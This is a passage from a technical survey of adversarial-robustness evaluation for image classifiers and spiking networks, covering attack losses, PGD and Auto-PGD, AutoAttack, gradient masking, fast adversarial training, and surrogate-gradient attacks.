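It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and it doesn't flatten out as the network becomes confident. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for finding the smallest change that produces a chosen class. Cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, did worst.

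The CW loss still grows and shrinks with the scores, so extreme scaling could cause trouble here as well. Croce and Hein therefore divide by another difference between scores, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. If all the scores are a hundred times larger, it is still −0.5, while the cross-entropy gradient has vanished. On individual networks the CW loss was never better than DLR by more than 5 points, and was worse by as many as 21.

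### Why fixed steps go round in circles

Even with a good loss, PGD with a fixed step size can get stuck in a cycle. In the two-input example where FGSM failed, ε = 1 and the loss changes by δ_1 + δ_2 − 3δ_1δ_2, so its gradient is (1 − 3δ_2, 1 − 3δ_1). Starting from the original input with α = 0.25, PGD moves to (0.25, 0.25), where both gradient entries are still positive, and then to (0.5, 0.5). There the gradient is (−0.5, −0.5), so PGD steps back to (0.25, 0.25) and alternates between these two points forever. It never raises the loss by more than about 0.31, although the corner (1, −1) would raise it by 3. PGD reaches that corner in six steps if it starts at (0.1, 0), which is one reason to use random starts.

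Any run of PGD with a fixed step must eventually repeat itself in this way. At each step a value moves up by α, moves down by α or stays the same, and is then clipped if it exceeds the limits. Each input can therefore take only a finite number of values, nine in this example, which gives 81 possible points in all. The next point depends only on the current one, so once the attack returns to a point, it follows the same path again. This assumes that the network always gives the same gradient at the same point, which is not true of a spiking network with random input spikes.

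A CIFAR-10 image has up to 9^3,072 such points, so their finite number doesn't guarantee an early repeat. Doldo and colleagues found that early repeats are nevertheless common at the boundary of the box. They suggest that when the nearest peak of the loss is outside the box, some values stay at their limits while others keep stepping back and forth across the best position, because the step is too long to land on it. They saw no cycles in the interior, although the two-input example cycles there. In an image with thousands of values, almost all of the box's volume is close to its boundary.

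The modified attack stores a short fingerprint of every perturbation it has tried. It stops and records a success when the network is wrong, or a failure when a fingerprint recurs. The measured accuracy is exactly the same as in a full run, because the steps after a recurrence could only repeat earlier ones. With a limit of 1,000 steps, this saved 42% to 92% of the steps on five ImageNet networks and 46% to 96% on three CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it saved about 96% for two networks and less than 2% for two others, whose attacks rarely repeated within the limit.

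When PGD cycles, we know only that it fails from this start with this step size and loss. The image may still have an adversarial example elsewhere within the budget, such as (1, −1) in the small example.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the attacker chooses only the total number of steps, not the step size. The attack starts with a step size of α = 2ε, which is large enough to cross the L-infinity ball in one step, and reduces it when progress stalls.

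With 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step, it also returns to the best point found so far. At a budget of 8/255, the step starts at 16/255, and four halvings reduce it to 1/255. The long early steps explore the box, and the shorter later ones can converge to a maximum of the loss that a fixed step would keep overshooting. Auto-PGD also uses momentum. Each move combines 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous move, and the result is projected again.

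Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were networks with misleading gradients, where very long fixed steps of 2ε worked best.

Doldo and colleagues dispute this advantage. In their tests on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, plain PGD with early stopping was clearly stronger than Auto-PGD on four, by 7 to 11 points. One of those results is hard to accept. For a CIFAR-10 network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but Croce and Hein measured 61.74% for the same network with the same attack and loss, and fewer steps. That is slightly below the 62.02% that Doldo and colleagues obtained with plain PGD. The discrepancy seems more likely to come from a difference in set-up than from a real weakness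 in Auto-PGD. Their ImageNet finding is more secure. On four of the five networks, plain PGD came within one point of a set of attacks that needs much more computation.

### AutoAttack and the claims it overturned

That set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built so that everyone could test defences in the same way without tuning anything. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
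- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 that is all of them.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the class.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients, with up to 5,000 tries per image.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components, and for all but one they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

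Five of the CIFAR-10 networks show how the failures came about. All figures are robust accuracies in percent at 8/255, or the nearly identical 0.031:

| Defence | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's PGD training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
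| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Undefeated by cross-entropy (Pang and colleagues, 2020) | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

Mądry's network lost only three points of accuracy, so the conjecture about gradient attacks has held up well for it. The two defences below it had reported much higher accuracies but turned out to be less robust. Their reported accuracies are close to those measured with Auto-PGD using cross-entropy, which suggests that the original tests failed mainly because of the loss. In the last row, 89.48% of images are still classified correctly after an attack with cross-entropy, but none are after an attack with a different loss.

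The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the input changes. Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients, did better against it than any gradient attack, and FAB failed on every image. When a random search beats an attack with full access to the gradients, the gradients are probably misleading, which is called gradient masking. The output of spiking neurons also jumps, so spiking networks may well have the same problem.

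Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench, which uses it for its public ranking, now lists the k-winners-take-all network at 7.40% accuracy after further runs of Square Attack and Auto-PGD. It also lists a network with MeanSparse, a step that filters small variations out of a trained network's internal signals. That network keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 73.10% when the attacker replaces the filter with a smooth stand-in during the backward pass. Surrogate gradients do the same for the spike function in a spiking network. A fixed set of attacks can't include a suitable stand-in for every new design, so a good AutoAttack score is weaker evidence of robustness when a network contains unusual components.

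### Robust accuracy in 2026

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues has the highest robust accuracy in RobustBench's ranking, 73.71%, and classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Mądry's network is 79th, and an undefended network has a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

The leader is a very large network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Typical figures are much lower. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated an average of 53.44% for the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, or about 56% without the four that have less than 2% accuracy under attack. For a small network, ResNet-18, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack with a low-compute form of adversarial training. A similarly small network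 on RobustBench, trained with 100 million synthetic images, reaches 58.50%.

Accuracy under attack is even lower on harder datasets. The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench has about 42.7% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 75.22% on clean images. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, Bunzel's average for 30 networks is 46.69%.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each defended CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points. A claim that a network resists PGD at 8/255 with no loss of clean accuracy and no adversarial training would therefore be extraordinary, and a flawed attack would be the first explanation to check.

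### Common coding errors

The best-known error is applying the budget to standardised inputs. Many networks expect each colour channel to have its mean subtracted and then be divided by its standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If a program adds 8/255 to the standardised image, the original pixel changes by only 0.25 × 8/255, or about 2/255. The attack then has about a quarter of its intended budget, and the network appears more robust than it is.

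Clipping a standardised image to the range from 0 to 1 has the opposite effect. Zero is now the average brightness, so the clip raises every darker value to the average. This badly distorts the image, and the resulting errors are counted as successful attacks. The simplest fix is to make normalisation the first layer of the network, so that the attack works on raw pixels. Durgule avoids the problem by not normalising, while *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* converts the budget into standardised units.

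Another error is to clip each step instead of the total change. Carlini and Wagner's printed formula for the iterative attack contains this error, although their description in words is correct. Since α is smaller than ε, clipping a single step does nothing, so 20 steps of 2/255 can change a value by 40/255, five times the budget of 8/255. Measuring the largest difference between the attacked image and the original shows the mistake.

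Finally, a program may return the wrong point. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last image of the run even when only an earlier one had fooled the network. If an attack alternates between successful and unsuccessful points, the result then depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Storing the best image found so far fixes this, and stopping at the first success also saves time.

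## Why a random start helps

PGD usually starts at a random point inside the budget, and careful evaluations repeat it from several such points. This can help in three ways. A random start moves the attacker away from the original image, where the gradient may be misleading. Repeated starts find different maxima of the loss, so the attacker can keep the best one. In adversarial training, random starts change the examples the network learns from, which can determine whether fast one-step training works at all. The evidence differs for each, and researchers still disagree about why random starts help in training.

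### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients vanish or are misleading, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. In the simple case, the network is so confident that its gradients round to zero. In the harder case, the gradient is large but points in the wrong direction.

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel value by up to ε = 8 levels. As the value increases, the loss falls by 1 per level between −1 and +1 from the original value, and rises by 1 per level everywhere else. The gradient at the original value is negative, so FGSM moves to −8, where the loss is 6 lower than at the start. The best change is +8, which raises the loss by 6. PGD with steps of 2 also fails if it starts at the original value. It moves to −2, where the gradient is positive, steps back to 0, and repeats this forever. But if a random start puts the value at +4, the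 gradient there is positive, and one step of 4 reaches +8.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) showed that one-step adversarial training can produce networks whose loss is so sharply curved around each image that the one-step attack goes in a useless direction. The training rewards a low loss on one-step adversarial images, which a network can achieve through this curvature instead of by becoming robust.

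One test used an Inception v3 network from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that had been trained on one-step attacks. The perturbations from one-step and multi-step attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 on this network, compared with 0.13 on an ordinary Inception v3. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. The adversarially trained network's gradients were also larger on average, 0.17 against 0.10, so a flat loss does not explain why the one-step attack failed.

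One-step attacks that used the trained network's own gradients caused an error rate of 26.6%, but transfer attacks, which used images made on a different, undefended network, caused 36.3%. An attacker should not do better without the trained network's weights than with them, so this result is good evidence of gradient masking.

### R+FGSM

Tramèr and colleagues then designed R+FGSM, which spends part of the budget on a random step before it computes the gradient:

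x′ = x + α·sign(r), where r is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution,

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(f(x′), y)), followed by the usual clipping to the pixel range.

R+FGSM's random step and gradient step together move each input value by at most ε. With α = ε/2, as in the original tests, each value has about an even chance of returning to its original level or ending a full ε away in the direction of the gradient's sign. If the loss were linear, R+FGSM would raise it by half as much as FGSM on average, so any advantage over FGSM has to come from a better gradient after the random step.

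Their main comparison, on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/256, used targeted versions of the attacks, which step towards the class that the network considers least likely. The figures are error rates in percent:

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
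| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

The random step helped against all five networks, so gradients at the original image are somewhat misleading even for ordinary networks. It helped far more against the adversarially trained Inception v3, where the plain one-step attack had raised the error rate by less than five percentage points from 22.0% on clean images. Against this network, a random first step even worked better than a first step along the gradient.

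A random first step helps only if the gradient is more useful elsewhere within the budget. It doesn't help when gradients round to zero throughout the budget, or when the attack uses the exact gradient of a spiking network, which is zero almost everywhere. Training on R+FGSM images also doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks. A network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way on MNIST correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD images.

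The attack is still common in work on spiking networks, usually under the name RFGSM. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, ran it on ten spiking networks with direct coding. Each network's accuracy was within one percentage point of its accuracy under ten-step PGD. They did not report results for plain FGSM, so we can't tell how much the random step contributed. The name is also ambiguous, since they explain the attack with the reasoning of Tramèr and colleagues but cite, for their experiments, a 2020 paper that uses a different random start and a longer gradient step.

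### What a random start costs

A random start can place a pixel's perturbation near the edge of the box opposite the one the gradient points toward, and the attack then needs extra steps to cross. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, which lets a perturbation move at most 14 levels. If it starts at −8 and the gradient is positive at every step, it ends at +6, two levels short of the edge.

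For these settings the cost is small. A value that starts at −6 or above still reaches +8, and with a uniformly random start this happens 14 times in 16. More generally, write P for the longest path, which is the step size times the number of steps. If the gradient's sign never changes and P is between 0 and 2ε, the average shortfall is

(2ε − P)² / (4ε).

With ε = 8 and steps that add up to P = 14, the average shortfall is 4/32, or an eighth of a level. If the steps add up to only ε, as in ten steps of ε/10, the average shortfall is ε/4. Half the values fail to reach the edge, whereas an attack from the original image would bring all of them to it. A random start therefore weakens an attack with too few steps, unless it helps the attack escape a misleading gradient or find a better maximum. Steps that add up to at least 2ε eliminate the shortfall.

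### Restarts and the best of several maxima

A restart repeats the attack from a new random starting point. An image counts as robust only if every run fails, so extra restarts can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it.

If one start finds a successful perturbation with probability p, then R independent starts find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^R.

In the single-pixel example, PGD with steps of 2 reaches +8 from any start above +1. Those starts cover 7/16 of the range, so one random start succeeds 44% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 94% of the time. Restarts are much less useful when p, the chance that a single start succeeds, is small. At p = 1%, at least one of twenty starts succeeds only 18% of the time.

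Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, with steps of 0.01. The figures are robust accuracies in percent:

| Steps per run | One start | Twenty starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 89.3 |

Twenty starts lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with 40 steps and by 2.5 points with 100. Part of the first drop could come from the short path, since 40 steps cover 0.4 and the box is 0.6 wide. But 100 steps can cross the whole box, and restarts still helped almost as much, so different starts must have led to different results for some images. The extra search took much more computation, because twenty runs of 40 steps need 800 gradients per image, compared with 100 for a single 100-step run.

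In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found much smaller gains on ImageNet. At ε = 2/255, one of their networks had 43.46% accuracy with one start and 43.43% with ten. The largest drop in any of their ImageNet comparisons was 1.1 points. Their budgets were far smaller than 0.3, which may be why the starting point mattered so little.

The attacker can also choose starts that diversify the network's outputs, since two random points in the box may differ in thousands of pixels and still give nearly the same class scores. In output-diversified initialisation, the attacker draws a random weight for each class score, takes a few sign steps that increase the weighted sum of the scores, and begins PGD from the result. New weights for each restart push the outputs towards different mixtures of classes. This requires a few extra gradient computations per restart, and because it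 depends on gradients, it cannot overcome gradient masking that affects the whole box.

### Do similar losses mean that PGD has found the best maximum?

In a much larger search on several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box and continued each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

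The runs found different maxima, about as far apart as two random points in the box, with perturbations almost at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. This was the main evidence for the conjecture that PGD is about as strong as a gradient attack can be.

Random starts can't prove that no better maximum exists, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that there could be isolated maxima with a much higher loss. If 100,000 starts never lead to such a maximum, the share of the L-infinity box that leads to it is probably below about 3 in 100,000. But in an image with 3,072 values, a region with a tiny share of the volume can still span most of the allowed range for every value. Suppose the starts that lead to the best maximum fill a smaller box that covers 99% of each value's range.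 That box has 0.99^3,072 of the total volume, or about 4 in 100 trillion, so random starts would almost never land in it.

A bigger concern is that all the runs use the same loss and the same kind of step, so they can all fail for the same reason. The defence that resisted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but lost all its accuracy under another loss is an extreme case. If the loss was at fault, no number of random starts would reliably have revealed the problem.

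*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports a milder version of this. Pan and Yao trained ResNet-18, a small network, with more than twenty methods and attacked the trained models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The model trained with LIET, a fast method, had 56.69% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 55.97% under fifty steps, so the attack seemed to have converged. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 49.99%. Pan and Yao concluded that PGD alone may overestimate robustness.

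The conjecture has held up better for networks trained on PGD, such as Mądry and colleagues' original network. So similar losses from many starts are decent evidence that more restarts of the same attack won't help, but weak evidence that a different attack won't.

### Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting

Random starts matter even more in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images, they used one random start per image on each pass through the data, because the next pass would bring a new one. The choice of start can be critical when the attack takes a single step per image, but it is not when the attack takes seven.

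FGSM training can fail through label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, a simple pattern of +ε and −ε, and a network can learn to recognise the label from this pattern instead of from the image. It then does better on attacked images than on clean ones, as the FGSM-trained network in the 2017 comparison did. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* got its best results from one-step training with attacks aimed at a random class or the least likely class, neither of which needs the correct label.

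Masking makes the training images weaker as well as easier to recognise, so label leaking is only part of the explanation. Tramèr and colleagues tested one-step images made on two versions of Inception v3 against an undefended Inception v4. Images from the ordinary version caused an error rate of 39.2%, but images from the adversarially trained version caused only 31.1%. Inception v4 was not trained on either kind of perturbation, so it could not have learned to infer labels from them.

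The failure can also be sudden. In what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD collapses to about zero within an epoch or so (one pass through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded it around epoch 23 of an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10. PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who checked only FGSM would have mistaken the failure for a large gain in robustness.

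They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point in the box. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 at the same moment. The loss inside the box went from almost linear to so curved that FGSM no longer found strong attacks, which is a form of gradient masking that develops during training.

A three-step attack can also fail to reveal catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse, while ten-step PGD broke the same network.

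### The recipe of Wong, Rice and Kolter

Before 2020, most researchers regarded FGSM training as useless against PGD. Wong and colleagues made it work with a small change:

1. Draw a random change for each value, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient there and take one sign step of size 1.25ε.
3. Clip the total change to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights on the resulting image.

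They combined this with two standard ways to speed up training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
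| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| PGD with seven steps | | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

The random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%. PGD training scored more than four points higher than the best one-step result but took over five times as long. A shorter run of one-step training with a random start reached 45% in six minutes.

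Wong and colleagues suggested that the training examples need to cover the whole box. FGSM from the original image changes every value by exactly ε, apart from clipping at the pixel range, so the training examples never include smaller changes. A step of 2ε has the same effect, because it carries every value to the edge wherever it starts, and training with that step also collapsed. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes tended to lie between zero and the edge, where there had been no training examples.

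R+FGSM, which allows only a few possible perturbation values, also fits this explanation. Over ten MNIST training runs, it gave an average accuracy of 34.58% against PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed badly. A uniform start with a full-sized step gave 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

### The objection: shorter perturbations

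Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the coverage explanation. They trained a network with ten-step PGD but moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the box, so that every value changed by exactly +ε or −ε. If the network needed examples from the interior, its robustness should have fallen. Its robustness was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. This is strong evidence that a network can become robust without interior examples, at least when a multi-step attack chooses the corners.

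Their alternative was that the random start makes the average perturbation shorter. Clipping cuts off part of the step for some values, and others never reach the edge. For a step of size α between 0 and 2ε, the root-mean-square change per value is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With a random start and the recommended step size α = 1.25ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is 0.89ε, or about 7 levels when ε is 8, while plain FGSM changes every value by the full 8. The error of a linear approximation to the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a smaller perturbation makes the one-step attack more accurate.

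If this explanation is right, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should work just as well, and it did. With training stopped before any collapse, accuracy under PGD was 45.35% for the shorter step and 45.60% for the random start, compared with 36.35% for the full FGSM step. The table above is consistent with this, since the previous batch's perturbation worked almost as well as a random one.

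The random start also only raised the ε at which FGSM training collapsed. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training worked up to ε = 6/255 with plain FGSM and up to 9/255 with the random start, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a different cure, GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)), averaged over images and random changes η in the box.

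The penalty is zero when both gradients point the same way, so it keeps the loss close to linear. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower.

They also produced a collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, which shows that the problem doesn't require depth. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find a similar cause in deep networks.

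### More noise, no clipping

If short perturbations were the key, longer ones should make matters worse. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found the opposite. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise η uniformly between −2ε and 2ε, computes the gradient at x + η, and adds a full step of ε without clipping the total back to the budget:

x_train = x + η + ε·sign(∇L(f(x + η), y)).

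A training image can differ from the original by up to 3ε per value. If the noise is unrelated to the gradient's sign, the root-mean-square change is √(4/3 + 1)·ε, or about 1.53ε, well above FGSM's ε. Yet N-FGSM avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) at budgets where the smaller perturbations of Wong and colleagues failed. It roughly matched GradAlign with a third of the computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) also proposed treating the noise as part of the image rather than part of the attack.

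Larger FGSM steps without noise also led to zero accuracy under PGD. With noise up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero, so larger steps needed more noise. The default settings also failed in a few cases. For example, a wider network needed noise up to 4ε at a budget of 16/255.

The two results are compatible if success depends on the loss staying nearly linear over the length of the step. With a shorter step, the linear approximation only has to hold over a smaller distance. Strong noise seems to smooth the loss itself, and de Jorge and colleagues found that their networks had a regular loss surface, like that of networks trained with GradAlign. The shorter step probably explains much of the success of the 2020 recipe, but it can't be the general explanation.

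A single training run is a poor guide to whether a random start helps. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) saw a collapse with the random start but not with plain FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues saw the reverse, with accuracy under PGD of 16.49% for the random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion warned that repeating the experiment with many random seeds would take too much computation.

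### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Pan and Yao gave the main cures a fairer comparison by using the same network and training settings for all of them. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with the standard deviation over three runs:

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
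| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 2,647 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD during training, usually from before a collapse. The random start helps on average, but its results vary by far the most. N-FGSM gains almost five more points without extra computation. FGSM-PGI, which starts from perturbations found earlier in training rather than from noise, does better still. A well-chosen start therefore seems better than a random one.

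A random start does not guarantee stable training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* starts each training attack at a random offset of half the budget and adds two penalties to keep clean and attacked outputs similar. Training still collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs.

That paper looks for the cause in the weights. A running average of the weights, kept during training, stayed robust through the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so minimizing the loss did almost nothing to push the weights back. The proposed fix checks accuracy under PGD after each epoch and resets the weights to their average if accuracy has dropped by more than eight points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with this fix ended in collapse, but the paper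 calculates that four runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53%. The reset also failed to rescue plain FGSM training, in which the average drifts along with the weights.

Other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. In this case, the trigger is the pattern of the training attack, which is close to the older idea of label leaking. These accounts could all be partly right, since one describes how the weights change during training and the others describe what the network has learned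 by the end.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a noise-free fix for catastrophic overfitting, and *SORA* (2026) lists a family of methods that adjust the step size during training instead of adding noise.

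## Backpropagating through spikes with surrogate gradients

The exact gradient of a spiking network is zero for almost every image, so most attackers compute a substitute with spatio-temporal backpropagation (STBP), a training method that Wu, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Spatio-Temporal Backpropagation for Training High-performance Spiking Neural Networks* (2017). STBP applies the chain rule through every layer and time step, and replaces the derivative of each spike with a smooth function. The attacker chooses that function, and a better choice can more than double the attack's success rate on the same network.

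### Unrolling the network over time

STBP treats a spiking network as T copies of the same network, one per time step, and links each neuron to its own copy at the next step. Signals travel from layer to layer within a step, and from step to step within a neuron. The unrolled network has no loops, so the ordinary chain rule works on it. Engineers have long used this method, called backpropagation through time, to train recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in as input.

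The neurons follow the LIF rule from the first section. The input to layer l at step t is a weighted sum of the previous layer's spikes plus a constant:

I_l[t] = W_l·s_(l−1)[t] + b_l,

where W_l stands for the layer's weights and b_l for its constants.

A potential u_l[t] affects the loss in two ways. It determines whether the neuron spikes at step t, and if the neuron doesn't spike, part of the potential carries over to step t+1. A spike s_l[t] also has two effects, because it enters the next layer and resets the neuron's own potential. The chain rule adds up these effects:

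∂L/∂s_l[t] = W_(l+1)ᵀ·∂L/∂u_(l+1)[t] − τ·u_l[t]·∂L/∂u_l[t+1]

∂L/∂u_l[t] = h(u_l[t])·∂L/∂s_l[t] + τ·(1 − s_l[t])·∂L/∂u_l[t+1]

The spatial term, which contains W_(l+1)ᵀ, gives each neuron a weighted sum of the next layer's derivatives at the same time step. The temporal terms, which contain t+1, come from the same neuron one step later. The surrogate function h replaces the true derivative ∂s/∂u.

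The calculation starts at the output layer and the last time step. There is no later step, so the temporal terms are zero, and the derivative of the loss replaces the spatial term. The calculation then proceeds backwards through the layers and time steps to the image.

The term −τ·u_l[t]·∂L/∂u_l[t+1] describes how a spike lowers the next potential through the reset. Wu and colleagues kept this term, but many programs drop it and treat the reset as a constant. Two attacks that both use "STBP" can therefore compute slightly different gradients.

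### From several time steps to one image

Under direct coding, the same image x enters the network at every step, so a change to one pixel changes all T inputs. The gradient for the image is therefore the sum of the gradients at the separate steps:

∂L/∂x = W_1ᵀ·∂L/∂u_1[1] + W_1ᵀ·∂L/∂u_1[2] + … + W_1ᵀ·∂L/∂u_1[T].

The attacker sums each pixel's gradients over all time steps and then takes the sign. If a pixel has gradients of 0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 at four time steps, the sum is 0.2, so the attacker raises the pixel even though three of the four gradients are negative. Averaging over the T time steps instead of summing gives the same sign. FGSM does this calculation once, and PGD repeats it at each iteration.

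Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* that averaging gradients hides differences between time steps. Their attack uses the gradients at specific steps and succeeds more often than attacks with averaged gradients. However, if an attack gives each step its own perturbation, it changes a sequence of frames rather than a single image, and some of its advantage may come from that extra freedom.

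### The usual surrogates

Write d = u − V_th for the distance between the potential and the threshold. The common surrogates are:

- Rectangle: h = 1/a if |d| < a/2, and 0 otherwise, where a is the total width.
- Triangle: h = max(0, γ − |d|)/γ², where γ is half the width of the base.
- Arctangent: h = α / (2·(1 + (π·α·d/2)²)), where a larger α gives a sharper peak.

Each curve encloses an area of 1, because the spike function rises by 1. The rectangle gives the same gradient to all potentials inside its window and zero to the rest. The triangle gives larger gradients to potentials nearer the threshold. The arctangent also peaks at the threshold but never reaches zero, so even a neuron far from spiking passes on a small gradient.

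Researchers have used the rectangular surrogate since the early STBP papers, including *Direct Training for Spiking Neural Networks* (2018). *Learning Neuron Dynamics within Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) still describes it as a common choice and notes that its width typically stays constant during training. Wu and colleagues define "width" as the rectangle's total width, whereas *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* defines it as half the total, so a rectangle of "width 1" in that paper covers a range of 2.

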